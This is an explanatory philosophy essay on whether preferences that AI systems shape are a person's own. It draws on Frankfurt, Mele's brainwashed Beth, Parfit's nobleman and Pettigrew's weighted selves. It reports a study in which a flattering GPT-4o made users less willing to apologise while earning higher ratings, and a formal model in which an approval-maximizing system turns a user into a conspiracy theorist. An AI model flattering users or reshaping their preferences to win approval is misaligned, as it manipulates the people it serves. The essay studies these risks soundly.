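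Both studies are only evidence for a counterfactual claim about what people would want under conditions that nobody has produced. Metapsychology's review of Railton's essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, explains that on his view facts about the actual person make such a claim true. What Alice's advisor would want for her depends on how Alice is now, much as a sugar lump's solubility depends on its present structure. Dropping the lump into water is a good test of solubility because water doesn't make sugar soluble. A briefing, however, may change the wants it is meant to reveal. If it gives Alice a fear of burgers that accurate information alone would not have given her, her new answer reflects the briefing and not what she was already disposed to want.

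As in the interview about how a desire was formed, an evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing the answers given after differently written briefings. Even if the answers agree, the briefings may have left out the same fact.

Someone also has to decide which beliefs count as false, which alternatives to mention and how to balance them. This is easy enough for calories. But on the death penalty or felons' voting rights, the people who write the briefing have their own opinions, and a fact that one side thinks essential the other may consider a distraction. Organisers of deliberative polls try to manage this by having experts from different sides check the materials. An AI company testing its own product might be tempted to have the assistant write the briefing, since the assistant already knows so much about the user. But Alice's assistant learned to choose its words by their effect on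 her satisfaction, and it could calm her a second time using only true statements.

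## Does it matter how a preference came about?

Frankfurt would ask Alice only how she now regards her taste for burgers, whereas Christman and Mele would also ask how she acquired it. Philosophers test whether the past matters in itself by comparing imaginary people who have the same attitudes now but different pasts.

Cyr, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, retells Mele's comparison of Ann and Beth, the best-known one. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth, an equally talented colleague, values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has worked out over many years. She is confident that long days in the office would ruin the richness of her life. Their dean wants her to be like Ann. Without telling either woman, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give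 Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase any that compete with it. Beth becomes, in the relevant respects, Ann's psychological twin. She then stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript, which she would not have done before.

*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) quotes Mele as saying that Beth reflects on her new values, finds that they fully support a life of philosophy, and embraces that life wholeheartedly. Mele still thinks she has only "ersatz self-government", because the dean and his helpers took control of the direction of her life, while Ann developed her values herself.

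Weimer sets out the argument that such twins support. Ann and Beth now have the same mental structure, but Ann's devotion to philosophy is autonomous and Beth's is not, so present mental structure can't be all that determines whether a desire is autonomous. The argument is valid, so a hierarchical theorist has to deny a premise. David Shoemaker denies that the twins have the same mental structure because, he argues, people under mind control can't reflect critically on their implanted motives. Weimer answers that the brainwashers needn't remove that ability if they make the new values so central that Beth seldom thinks to question them.

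Much of the writing on Beth is about moral responsibility, meaning whether she deserves praise or blame for what she does afterwards. Mele also uses her case to discuss autonomy. Most of the arguments apply to both responsibility and autonomy, but one important argument does not.

### Frankfurt's answer

Frankfurt denies the other premise and holds that Beth's devotion is as much her own as Ann's. In a passage quoted in Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025), he says that when someone is wholeheartedly behind the desire he acts on, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as his responsibility is concerned. Frankfurt does require the person's desires and attitudes to be fairly well integrated with each other, since otherwise they aren't genuinely his.

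The proviso lets Frankfurt reject many cases of mind control without looking at anyone's past. In the thriller *The Manchurian Candidate*, brainwashers make soldiers say and do things in ways that bypass the soldiers' own values. Talbert also discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who feels driven to turn on every radio he sees, although he has no interest in hearing anything. Someone with a single planted craving might be like that. In both cases, the person's present psychology is enough to show that something has gone wrong. Hierarchical and historical theories have to disagree only when a manipulator changes a person's whole outlook, as the dean does.

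Talbert agrees with Frankfurt about those cases too, and makes a stronger case for the view than Frankfurt did. He argues that Beth's new values are hers because they inform her judgments about what to do, so her actions can be explained by her own reasons. People who deal with her have to respond to who she is now, rather than who she was last month. Suppose that, in her new zeal, she deliberately injures Ann to hold back Ann's research. If Ann is not entitled to blame her, Ann has to treat the injury like an accident or an attack by a wild animal, even though Beth was calm and reflective when she chose to hurt her.

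He also doubts that Beth could go ten years without doing anything that deserves praise or blame. Yet if the brainwashing taints her acceptance of her values on the first day, it should taint any later acceptance too, so it is unclear what could change in the meantime.

The story is disturbing partly because of the dean. If a stroke had given Beth the same values, nobody would have wronged her, but she would be in the same state of mind. Talbert concludes that whether Beth was wronged is a separate question from whether she is now responsible. A historical theorist can reply that the stroke would also undermine her autonomy, and Mele's account of bypassing doesn't require a manipulator. But anyone who feels that the stroke victim has simply changed, while the dean's victim has lost control of her life, should suspect that they are reacting to the dean's wrongdoing.

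Talbert's most general argument concerns another of Mele's characters, a killer called Chuck. As a boy, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but sometimes felt guilty, so he deliberately trained himself out of the guilt. Mele holds Chuck responsible for his murders, but does not hold a kind woman responsible if psychologists give her Chuck's values overnight. Talbert argues that people only set out to become ruthless if that life already seems worth choosing to them, and Chuck never chose to be that sort of person. If Chuck has to be responsible for his values, it seems he must also be responsible for whatever led him to adopt them, and so on back into his childhood. Critics of Frankfurt object that his theory needs an endless series of higher-order desires, and Talbert replies that their own view has a similar problem because it needs an endless series of earlier choices.

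Unlike the others, the argument about blame doesn't carry over to autonomy. Ann's grievance depends on the contempt in Beth's action, but Beth's autonomy depends on whether she is running her own life. Someone could consistently blame Beth for the injury and say that the dean chose the life she is leading. Talbert admits that Beth has lost a valuable opportunity to shape herself, but adds that the loss doesn't seem very great from her present point of view, since she is pleased with how she turned out. This wouldn't reassure a historical theorist, who would say that the dean produced her contentment too.

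### Agents without a past

Historical accounts also face an awkward case, that of a person with no history. Mele imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence with her beliefs, desires and values already in place, and who can shed any of those values. He argued in 1995 that, other things being equal, nothing stops her from holding them autonomously, even though she has only just begun to exist and so has not reflected on them or done anything to develop them.

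Whether a historical account counts Athena's values as autonomous depends on whether its condition is positive or negative. A positive condition requires a certain kind of past, such as one in which the person formed the value through her own reflection. Athena fails this condition, as would anyone at the first moment of her existence. A negative condition only rules out certain pasts, such as one in which something installed the value by bypassing the person's control over her own mind. Athena meets this condition because she had no capacities for control to bypass. The table shows whether each kind of theory counts the three women's values as autonomous.

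| | Ann | Beth | Athena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present wholehearted approval is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative historical condition | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive historical condition | Yes | No | No |

A negative condition also avoids much of Talbert's regress, because it doesn't require Chuck to have chosen the values that made him want to be ruthless. An investigator can stop once she has ruled out bypassing. Defenders of the condition still have to explain why being brainwashed at forty should matter so much more than being born with a cruel streak, since nobody controls either.

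Mele prefers a negative condition for moral responsibility too. He notes that requiring a person to have acted at least once before would add very little. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a more substantial positive condition. They hold that people must have come to see themselves as agents whose choices have effects and who are fair targets of praise and blame, and must have formed this view in an appropriate way and on the evidence. Mele's counterexample is Phil, a kind man who has long believed, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons give him the opposite belief overnight, and the next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Mele expects that few readers would deny Phil credit on the grounds that he got the belief from surgery instead of experience.

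On Donald Davidson's theory of how thoughts get their content, a being who had just popped into existence would have no thoughts, so Athena may be impossible. Mele's other example, the "minuteling", avoids this problem. Technicians grow a human body, keep it unconscious for years, and then give it a copy of a real person's psychology, complete with false memories. It then lives for at most a minute. Mele argues only that a theory shouldn't rule out by definition that a minuteling is responsible for what it decides. He takes no position on whether it is.

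Under Mele's current negative condition for responsibility, a person isn't responsible for an action if all of the following are true: his long-standing values ruled out even wanting to do it, he was responsible for having those values, recent manipulation without his consent radically transformed them, and the transformation left him either unable to do otherwise or able to do so only because of the implanted values. This covers adults with settled characters but not small children, who have no long-standing values to replace. Mele recognizes this gap. He imagines Mike, a little rascal to whom manipulators give a kind child's values while he sleeps. Mele is strongly disinclined to credit Mike with the next day's good deed, although the condition doesn't apply to him. The gap would matter for a child who grew up talking to an AI system, because the system might supply her first opinions about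 a subject instead of replacing old ones.

### What each side has to accept

If the dean's team had given Beth an urge to work and left the rest of her mind alone, she would resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and the urge would not be hers. On Frankfurt's view, it becomes hers because they also installed her approval of it. This view implies that a manipulator does less damage to his victim's present autonomy the more of her mind he changes. Frankfurt's defenders can still condemn the dean for taking over the earlier Beth's life without asking her, but they can't say that the later Beth fails to govern herself.

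Historical theorists have to accept that Beth may be clear-headed, honest and contented, and still be mistaken when she says that her values are her own. Ann couldn't rule out by reflection alone that somebody once implanted her values too. Historical theorists also have to say when Beth recovers her autonomy. In one of Mele's stories, after a year she embraces the implanted values because they support what she has always valued most, which the brainwashers left untouched. Cyr asks why this couldn't happen on the first day.

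Another problem is where influence becomes manipulation. Mele describes Carl, who has resolved to eat no snacks for six months and gives in to an urge about one day in ten. For fun, someone flashes a subliminal message that gives him another ordinary urge, and he gives in. Mele thinks Carl is plausibly still responsible, and Cyr agrees. But Cyr imagines a series of cases leading from Carl to Beth, each with a slightly more powerful influence than the last. Mele's view, as he has stated it, may imply that full responsibility suddenly becomes none at some point in the series.

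Cyr holds that a person's history can reduce her responsibility but can't remove it. The more her character is a matter of luck, the less control she has over what she does because of it. Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann would be. Cyr says the same about a despicable man who does something good after a sudden religious conversion. He deserves some credit, but much less than someone who had built a good character over many years. This view handles Carl's series well and would also suit autonomy, which seems to come in degrees too, but it doesn't include a way to measure the luck.

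Mele and Cyr also disagree about young children, who have to start being responsible at some point with a character they didn't choose. Cyr argues that Beth didn't choose hers either, so she must be responsible too. Mele replies that an ordinary child has some control over his values because he has learned from the consequences of his actions and adjusted his behaviour, whereas manipulated agents had no control over theirs. Cyr thinks that control too weak to make the child responsible can't set him apart from Beth. Mele's reply seems more convincing if the subject is autonomy, because a child who adjusts his own behaviour has already begun to govern himself.

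In *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, Matheson tries to separate such cases without appealing to history. He proposes that a person owns a mental state if it belongs to, or is partly grounded in, a coherent set of psychological states, and he explains coherence using narrative. On this account, Beth might not own her new devotion on the first morning, if she remembers years of preferring other things and nothing in those memories explains the change. But a more thorough team could also change her memories to fit the devotion.

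For judging influence, the problem for Frankfurt's side looks more serious. An evaluator can accept not knowing exactly when Beth recovers. It is harder to accept a standard under which a system that changes people's desires scores better if it also changes their attitudes to those desires, especially when developers train the system on those people's approval.

### Approval of a flattering chatbot

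No real brainwashing has been as thorough as the dean's, but an AI system can change someone's opinion and win their approval in the same conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on this with 1,604 people. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter their users too much. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people.

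In one experiment, 804 people imagined they had written one of four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged all four writers to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either defended the writer or agreed with the forum. On a seven-point scale, those who read the reply defending the writer rated themselves about two points more in the right and were about 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends.

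The live experiment is closer to ordinary use. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and kept the 800 who could recall a real conflict very like one of four examples, such as excluding someone, and who passed an attention check. Each participant discussed the conflict with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers randomly instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, or as the opposite. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point, or about 10%, less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% better, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

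The third experiment told half of its 801 participants that the reply came from a person. That half trusted it more, but the flattery influenced both groups' judgments about equally, so knowing that a machine wrote the reply didn't protect the others.

An evaluator who chose between the two versions by their ratings would have picked the one that made people less willing to apologise. Participants also described the flattering version as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one, which means many of the people who approved of it misunderstood what it was doing. In that respect they resemble Beth, who doesn't know about the brainwashers.

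The study had no neutral version, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. It is therefore unclear whether the flattering version made people surer of themselves, the critical version made them less sure, or both. In the live experiment, the critical version also condemned people whatever they had done, and nobody knows who was at fault in those quarrels. The claim that flattery distorted people's judgment is better supported for the Reddit cases, although even there the standard is the opinion of other Reddit users.

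Because participants rated the assistant and not the change in their own view, the study doesn't show whether anyone was alienated from that view in Christman's sense. The researchers collected all the ratings before telling participants that the AI's stance had been assigned in advance. They could then have asked whether people still saw the quarrel the same way and whether they were content to have been led to that view. In the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people see the sycophancy, much as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. If so, many participants would pass Frankfurt's test and fail Christman's. But others might say that they were in the right even though the chatbot would have agreed with anybody.

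Like the shifts that biased writing suggestions caused, these shifts would probably not count as compelled on Mele's theory, since participants could presumably change their minds the next day. They are much closer to Carl's case than to Beth's. They still matter because of their scale. In 2025, before the newest models existed, the researchers tested 11 models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

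### Whether intuitions about Beth are evidence

The case against Frankfurt relies heavily on readers feeling that Beth's devotion isn't really hers. Psychologists have studied where such feelings come from. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, found that people's own moral values influence what they take to be someone's true self, the person he is deep down. People were more likely to see it in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad.

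*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2015) reports five experiments that reused scenarios from earlier research. People tended to believe that everyone has a true self that calls them to behave well. This belief helped explain why moral opinions affect judgments that seem to have little to do with morality, such as whether someone is happy, what they value, and whether they have shown weakness of will.

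These findings are a problem for anyone who relies on Beth's case. Her old life had friends, variety and long evenings off, and many readers will think it better than working seventy or eighty hours a week at a desk. They may be reporting that preference when they say that the brainwashers took away the real Beth. Readers are even more likely to make this mistake about the kind woman with Chuck's values, because almost everyone thinks kindness is better than murder.

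One way to check is to reverse the story, so that the dean has Ann brainwashed into Beth's rounded way of life. If readers say that Ann has at last become herself, they are judging which life is better. If they say that she has lost control of her life just as Beth did, the history seems to matter to them regardless of which life is better. Mele's refusal to give credit to Mike, a child whom manipulators made nicer, is some evidence that history matters in this way. But Mele already had a theory when he considered the case, and the people in the true-self experiments presumably did not.

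The experiments may also show what authenticity means to most people rather than a mistake they make about it. If a person's true self is partly her better self, both hierarchical and historical theories have a problem, because they try to explain what makes a desire her own without judging whether it is good. Most philosophers in this debate would rather discount the intuitions than accept that authenticity depends partly on what is good. They have a practical reason to, because a panel deciding whether a user's new opinion on the death penalty was authentically hers would probably divide according to its members' own views.

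Even philosophers who know the cases well disagree about them. In *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2016), a philosopher who had previously defended the non-historical view develops a historical one, while remaining officially agnostic between the two. Arguments that don't depend on a reaction to Beth, such as Talbert's regress and the objection that Frankfurt's view favours thorough manipulators, should therefore count for more.

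## Which self decides: the one before, the one after, or an ideal one?

Beth didn't know that the dean was about to change her values, but some people foresee such a change and try to stop their later selves from acting on it. Derek Parfit describes one in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman, a socialist, will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises*, 2016). His ideals do fade, and when he inherits, he asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise.

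Someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. The wife thinks her husband can't release her, because she made her promise to the young socialist, who no longer exists. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) compares the older man to a son who tries to release his father from a promise the father made to the son's mother.

The young nobleman and the old one disagree about the land, but both may approve of their desires wholeheartedly and have come by them in ordinary ways, without brainwashing. Each could therefore pass both Frankfurt's test and Christman's.

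### The earlier self's claim

Parfit had given a basis for the wife's view in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), where he argued that being the same person over time consists in psychological and physical continuity, with no further, indivisible fact behind it. Psychological connections come in degrees, so a man of sixty may be only weakly connected to the man he was at twenty, and it can make sense to speak of an earlier and a later self.

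The same idea also weakens the earlier self's claim to decide. Parfit held that when the connections between earlier and later selves are weak, past commitments can bind a person less, because the later self may be distinct from the one who made them. If the old nobleman is a different man, the young socialist is planning to give away someone else's estate. The wife still has her promise to keep, and the peasants may have a claim of their own, but neither shows that the younger man should decide how the older one lives.

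Much of the sympathy for Parfit's nobleman probably comes from readers agreeing with him. If a young reactionary instead made his wife promise never to let him give land to the peasants, and he grew generous with age, few readers would want her to hold him to his youthful ideals.

A person's earlier self has a stronger claim to decide when he expects a temporary lapse than when he expects a lasting change of values. Odysseus, tied to the mast, will thank his sailors once the ship is out of earshot of the Sirens, so his earlier and later selves agree against the one in between. The nobleman never returns to his old view, so his later self does not side with the earlier one.

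### The later self's claim

The later self lives with the results and has usually seen more. People defer to that self whenever they decide to go for a run because they will be glad they did. Pettigrew thinks this reasoning is always faulty, and he gives a case where it clearly goes wrong. Deborah wants a baby. If she becomes pregnant now, a virus she is carrying makes it extremely likely that her child will develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. Whichever she does, she will love the child she has and be glad she had that one, so her future gladness is no reason to go ahead now. Like Mary, who approved of whichever health plan she got by default, Deborah will approve of either choice. Her later approval therefore can't favour one, but her present preference for a child without the risk favours waiting.

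Pettigrew also thinks that people who ask whether they will be glad make the wrong comparison. He imagines a cafeteria that offers two menus, each with a pill. The sorbet menu has lemon sorbet and a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet, but love dark chocolate ice cream even more. The chocolate menu has dark chocolate ice cream and a pill that makes her hate both desserts, but the ice cream slightly less.

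She should pick the sorbet menu. Yet if someone asks her afterwards whether she would rather have had the other dessert, she will say yes if she chose the sorbet menu and no if she chose the chocolate menu. She answers by judging both desserts by the tastes she has at that point, whereas Pettigrew judges each dessert by the tastes that come with it. An AI system could win endorsements the way the chocolate menu does, by making people think worse of everything, and worst of the alternatives.

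### Sharing the decision

Pettigrew's own answer divides the authority. He had spent more than ten years deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He proposes that a person is like a corporation, whose members are all her past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive, who has to decide on behalf of everyone. The value of an option *a* is then a weighted average:

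V(a) = α₁U₁(a) + α₂U₂(a) + … + αₙUₙ(a)

Here Uᵢ(a) is how much self *i* would value the life the person would lead if she chose *a*. The weights α sum to 1. When she is unsure what an option will lead to or what she will come to value, she averages over the possibilities, weighting each by how probable she thinks it is.

Equal weighting, though it seems fair, can favour a life that a person would value highly only after it had changed her. Aneri must choose between becoming a conservation officer, which suits her, and a police officer, which doesn't. She knows that police training tends to make people value conformity and would probably do the same to her. In one version with Pettigrew's numbers, her past, present and future selves would all value the conservation life at 6. Her past and present selves value the police life at 2, but after training she would value it at 18. With equal weights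 the police life averages (2 + 2 + 18) / 3, or about 7.3, which is more than 6, so she should take the job she now likes less. By the same arithmetic, someone in an oppressive society may do better to learn to approve of the oppression than to fight it, a result Pettigrew calls intolerable.

He therefore lets the weights depend on how closely each self is connected to the present one. A self counts for more if the present one has benefited from its sacrifices, shares its memories and beliefs, or has similar values. Aneri chooses conservation if her future police self gets a weight below a quarter. In another of his cases, Fernando can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, though he expects that when he retires he will want to keep the money for his children. If the weights depended only on distance in time, the retired Fernando's preference could outweigh his present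 one if it were intense enough. Because they also depend on values, his weight falls as his wishes become more extreme.

This is the most attractive of the three views for a person planning her own life, because it lets her change without having to trade her values for ones that are easier to satisfy. But whichever self is deciding sets the weights. The young nobleman gives little weight to his later, bourgeois self and binds him, while the old man gives little weight to his younger self and asks for the land. Both follow the rule correctly. Pettigrew accepts that preferences can reverse as weights shift, and denies that this makes people irrational. But the wife still needs to know which self to obey, and so does an assistant whose user has given it two conflicting sets of instructions.

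### Changes that nobody can assess in advance

Pettigrew's rule requires a person to estimate how much she would value a life she hasn't lived. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this is sometimes impossible. Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way, and some of these also change what they care about. Becoming a parent can do both. Before having a child, a woman doesn't know what it will be like for her, so she can't put a value on it by imagining it. She also doesn't know what she will care about afterward.

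She could ask other parents and use their answers to estimate her own odds. Pettigrew's rule allows this because it treats uncertainty about future values like uncertainty about the weather. Paul objects that someone who settles such a question by statistics, regardless of what she can imagine for herself, isn't choosing authentically. Paul suggests that people can decide whether to have such an experience based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

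Paul's argument weakens both selves' claim to decide. The earlier self doesn't know what she is accepting or refusing, and the later self does know but judges by values the experience gave her. Sobel raised the same problem for ideal advisors who try to compare many lives. Most AI influence isn't like becoming a parent, though. Someone who asks a system never to show him conspiracy theories has a fairly good idea of what he is turning down.

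### A model in which preferences change

Carroll and colleagues express the disagreement between selves mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decision-making. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward, a number that scores what happened. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward. The reward function stays fixed, so developers who use it to represent a person's preferences assume that those preferences stay fixed too.

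Their dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, θ (theta), which covers everything that affects how she scores the system's actions, including her beliefs and moods. The model has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩:

- S is the set of states of the outside world, and Θ the set of the person's possible cognitive states.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action *a* takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
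- R(θ, a) is the score that a person in state θ gives to action *a*. It can also depend on the state of the world.

The transition function T lets the system change the person as well as the world. The reward function R lets her score the same action differently before and after she changes, and judge what the system should do when she is in some other state of mind. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by the scores of every state of mind θ she could reach.

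Bob's situation is ambiguous in this sense. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy content, which puts or keeps him in the altered state, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. Showing the content scores −100 by his original preferences and 100 by his altered ones, while doing nothing scores 10 by his original preferences and −100 by his altered ones.

Suppose the system maximizes the sum of Bob's approval at each moment. The first act of influence happens while he still has his original preferences, so it scores −100, and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, influencing him every time scores −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, while doing nothing scores 10H. Over two steps that is 0 against 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three it is 100 against 30. A system that plans more than two steps ahead therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although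 he objected at the only step when he still had his original preferences.

A stronger objection only delays the point at which influence wins. If the first act scored −1,000, influence would still win from thirteen steps onward. The original Bob could give a lower score as the number of steps grows, but the altered Bob could then give a higher one, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation would never end. Adding the scores also assumes that a point of the original Bob's disapproval is worth as much as a point of the altered Bob's approval, an assumption that philosophers and economists have long disputed.

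Bob's case illustrates a general result, which Carroll and colleagues prove for a person with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If her average score per step can be higher after the change than any she could get without it, a system that maximizes the sum of her momentary approval will bring the change about, provided it plans far enough ahead. Planning over shorter periods removes some incentives of this kind but creates others. For example, a system that looks one step ahead will serve clickbait, because it ignores the disappointment that follows.

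### Whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system could have, each of which implies an answer to whose endorsement counts. They test the objectives on several small examples. One, adapted from Parfit, concerns Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lived as a poet, he would dislike it and score every further step at −10.

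The table covers six of the eight objectives. Bob starts with his original preferences. The person's initial state is θ₀, his state at step t is θₜ, and his final state is θ_H. Each sum runs over all the steps.

| Whose scores count | What the system maximises | What it does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The initial self | Σ R(θ₀, aₜ) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
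| The final self | Σ R(θ_H, aₜ) | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Encourages him to write until the last step |
| The self at each moment | Σ R(θₜ, aₜ) | Makes him a conspiracy theorist, given more than two steps | Leaves him alone |
| The self he would have been without the system | The same sum, with the θₜ that doing nothing would produce | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| One privileged self, θ* | Σ R(θ*, aₜ) | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
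| Every self he could reach | A policy that each θ scores at least as high as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

**The initial self** is the nobleman's choice, and it protects Bob only because he started out not wanting the content. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him again every few months may not help, because by then he will say that he likes what he sees. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learned Charlie's preferences when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, and that goes on encouraging those patterns even when he would otherwise have begun to question them. In Derek's case, the system makes him a poet because his initial self wants that, but this replaces the self it was serving with one who dislikes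 being a poet.

**The final self** has hindsight, but a system judged only by him gives no weight to what anyone thought earlier. Even with a single step, the system scores higher by changing Bob, because the changed Bob will score the act at 100, while an unchanged Bob would score inaction at 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge a response after reading it, and think the similarity may help explain why chatbots flatter users. In Derek's case, the system determines which self will judge it by timing its last action. It stops encouraging him at the last step, presumably because he then recovers his ambition and looks back with approval on years of writing that he disliked at the time.

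**The self at each moment** is the one a recommender system learns from, since every click comes from the person as he is then. This objective suits Derek best, because his unhappiness as a poet counts at every step. It fails in Bob's case for the reason seen in his sum.

**The self he would have been without the system** can change his mind, so this option doesn't hold him to what he wanted at the start. But people's preferences don't always develop well without interference, and a system with this objective wouldn't help them develop better ones. Without the system, Derek would keep his unfulfilled ambition, so the system acts on it and makes him a poet. It is also hard to say what doing nothing means for a social media feed, which has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that the choice is somewhat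 arbitrary.

**A privileged self** gives good results if someone picks the right one, and the paper puts Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition in this category. Picking the right self is hard, and even a well-chosen one (θ*) doesn't guarantee that the person will stay near it. For example, if the designers privilege the ambitious Derek, the system makes him a poet, and he stops being ambitious.

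**Every self he could become** has a say in Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. They allow only policies that every possible self (θ) scores at least as high as doing nothing, and among those they choose one that can't be improved for one self without being made worse for another. The original Bob scores every act of influence at −100, so the only policy left is to do nothing. For the same reason, Diana's AI trainer may never nudge her off the couch. The requirement permits only inaction whenever a person's possible selves disagree sharply. It also gives a veto to selves who never come to exist, including any that only a manipulator could produce.

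The other two objectives are variants. One forbids the system from altering the natural development of a person's preferences at all, which in most of the examples also leaves the system doing nothing. The other has the system look only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues judge the results by their own sense of what would be acceptable and invite readers to disagree.

### Where the philosophers fit

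On Frankfurt's view, the self at each moment decides, since he asks only what the person now wants to be moved by. But R, like a record of clicks, doesn't separate a craving from the person's opinion of it. Frankfurt adds this distinction to the model's θ.

Christman's condition resembles the final self's verdict, except that the person judges the trait she has acquired rather than the system's actions, and she considers how she acquired it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model can express a preference about being influenced only indirectly, through their scores for actions. They suggest letting R score the change from one θ to another, which they think might capture personal autonomy better. Christman would also want to know whether the altered Bob, when he gave his score, understood what had happened to him.

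Mele has no row in the table because he doesn't leave the matter to any self's approval. His view comes closest to the objective that forbids every change in how preferences develop, but he would forbid only changes that bypass a person's control and that she can't shed. The model doesn't include this distinction, because the action is called "influence" whether it works by argument or by trickery. If the distinction were added to the description of the actions, the system's objective could depend on it, but the designers would first have to decide what counts as trickery.

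Full-information theorists give authority to the informed self. Railton's ideal advisor also avoids Derek's problem, at least in principle. The ambitious Derek's scores are fixed and ignore how he will feel as a poet, whereas the advisor asks what to want for the man who will have to live as a poet. But Derek could probably never become such an advisor, so nobody could collect the advisor's scores.

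Pettigrew combines several rows. Each self in his scheme values the whole life, not just the moment when it exists. Suppose Bob's selves do this by adding up their scores for every step, and let w be the total weight given to the original Bob. A life of constant influence is then worth 100 − 200w per step, and a life without it is worth 10, so the system chooses influence if w is below 0.45. With three steps and equal weights, the original Bob gets a third of the weight, and the system converts him. If selves instead get more weight the closer their values are to the original Bob's, the altered Bob gets little weight and the system doesn't convert the original. But Pettigrew meant the weights for a person choosing for herself, and when a system chooses, its designers set them.

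### The same numbers for a trainer and a propagandist

Diana's scores in the appendix are the same as Bob's, with her AI trainer's nudge in place of the conspiracy content and the energetic Diana in place of the altered Bob. The actions also lead from one state to the other in the same way. Any objective that relies only on the structure of the model will therefore treat the two cases alike. If it keeps Bob as he was, it also keeps Diana inactive, and if it leads to her becoming active, it also leads to Bob becoming a conspiracy theorist. Someone who thinks the original Bob and the energetic Diana are both right can't find an objective of this kind that gives both results.

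Pettigrew's rule runs into the same problem if closeness of values alone sets the weights, because Diana's two sets of scores are as far apart as Bob's. His other grounds for weighting could distinguish the two cases by using facts that aren't in the scores. The energetic Diana exists a few minutes later and shares nearly all of the tired Diana's memories and beliefs, whereas Bob, once he is a conspiracy theorist, may have lost many of the beliefs he started with.

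A defender of the model can reply that it should then include them and whatever else makes the difference. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that anyone could get all of it from people as scores. Schools show how much the model would have to include. A boy who hates reading might score each lesson at −100, and at 100 once he has come to love books. Those numbers would be the same whether his teacher had found him stories he liked or frightened him into it.

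## Can a person endorse something and still not be autonomous?

Under every objective that Carroll and colleagues compare, Bob himself judges his life, in one state of mind or another. Some philosophers think that what a person approves of, or the position she is in, could keep her from governing herself even if every version of her approved of the way she lives.

Hierarchical, historical and full-information accounts are content-neutral in their standard forms. They set conditions on how a person reflects, how she acquired a desire or how much she knows, but any desire that meets the conditions counts as autonomous, whatever its content.

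### The contented slave

In his 1988 book, Dworkin accepts that a person can be autonomous even if she wants to act at someone else's command and defines herself as a slave. Because he also requires procedural independence, a slave whose master broke her will doesn't qualify. But if she reached this attitude on her own, critics can object that her life is degrading or unjust, but not that she lacks autonomy. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* states more generally that any values are consistent with autonomy as long as one accepts them on one's own.

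The reasoning about willing slaves also applies to nuns who promise obedience, soldiers who follow orders, and the many patients who let a doctor decide. If autonomy required people to make up their own minds about everything, it would conflict with loyalty, faith and trust in experts. Dworkin thought this conflict counted against the requirement rather than against people who defer to others.

Christman's reasons are more political. A review of his 2009 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a military code of honour demanding unconditional obedience. Some theories imply that an officer who lives by such a code isn't autonomous, even if he affirms it wholeheartedly after long reflection. Christman calls these theories perfectionist, meaning that they build a particular ideal of the good life into the conditions for autonomy. He thinks that people fighting oppression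 need a framework that "leaves the most room for disparate voices".

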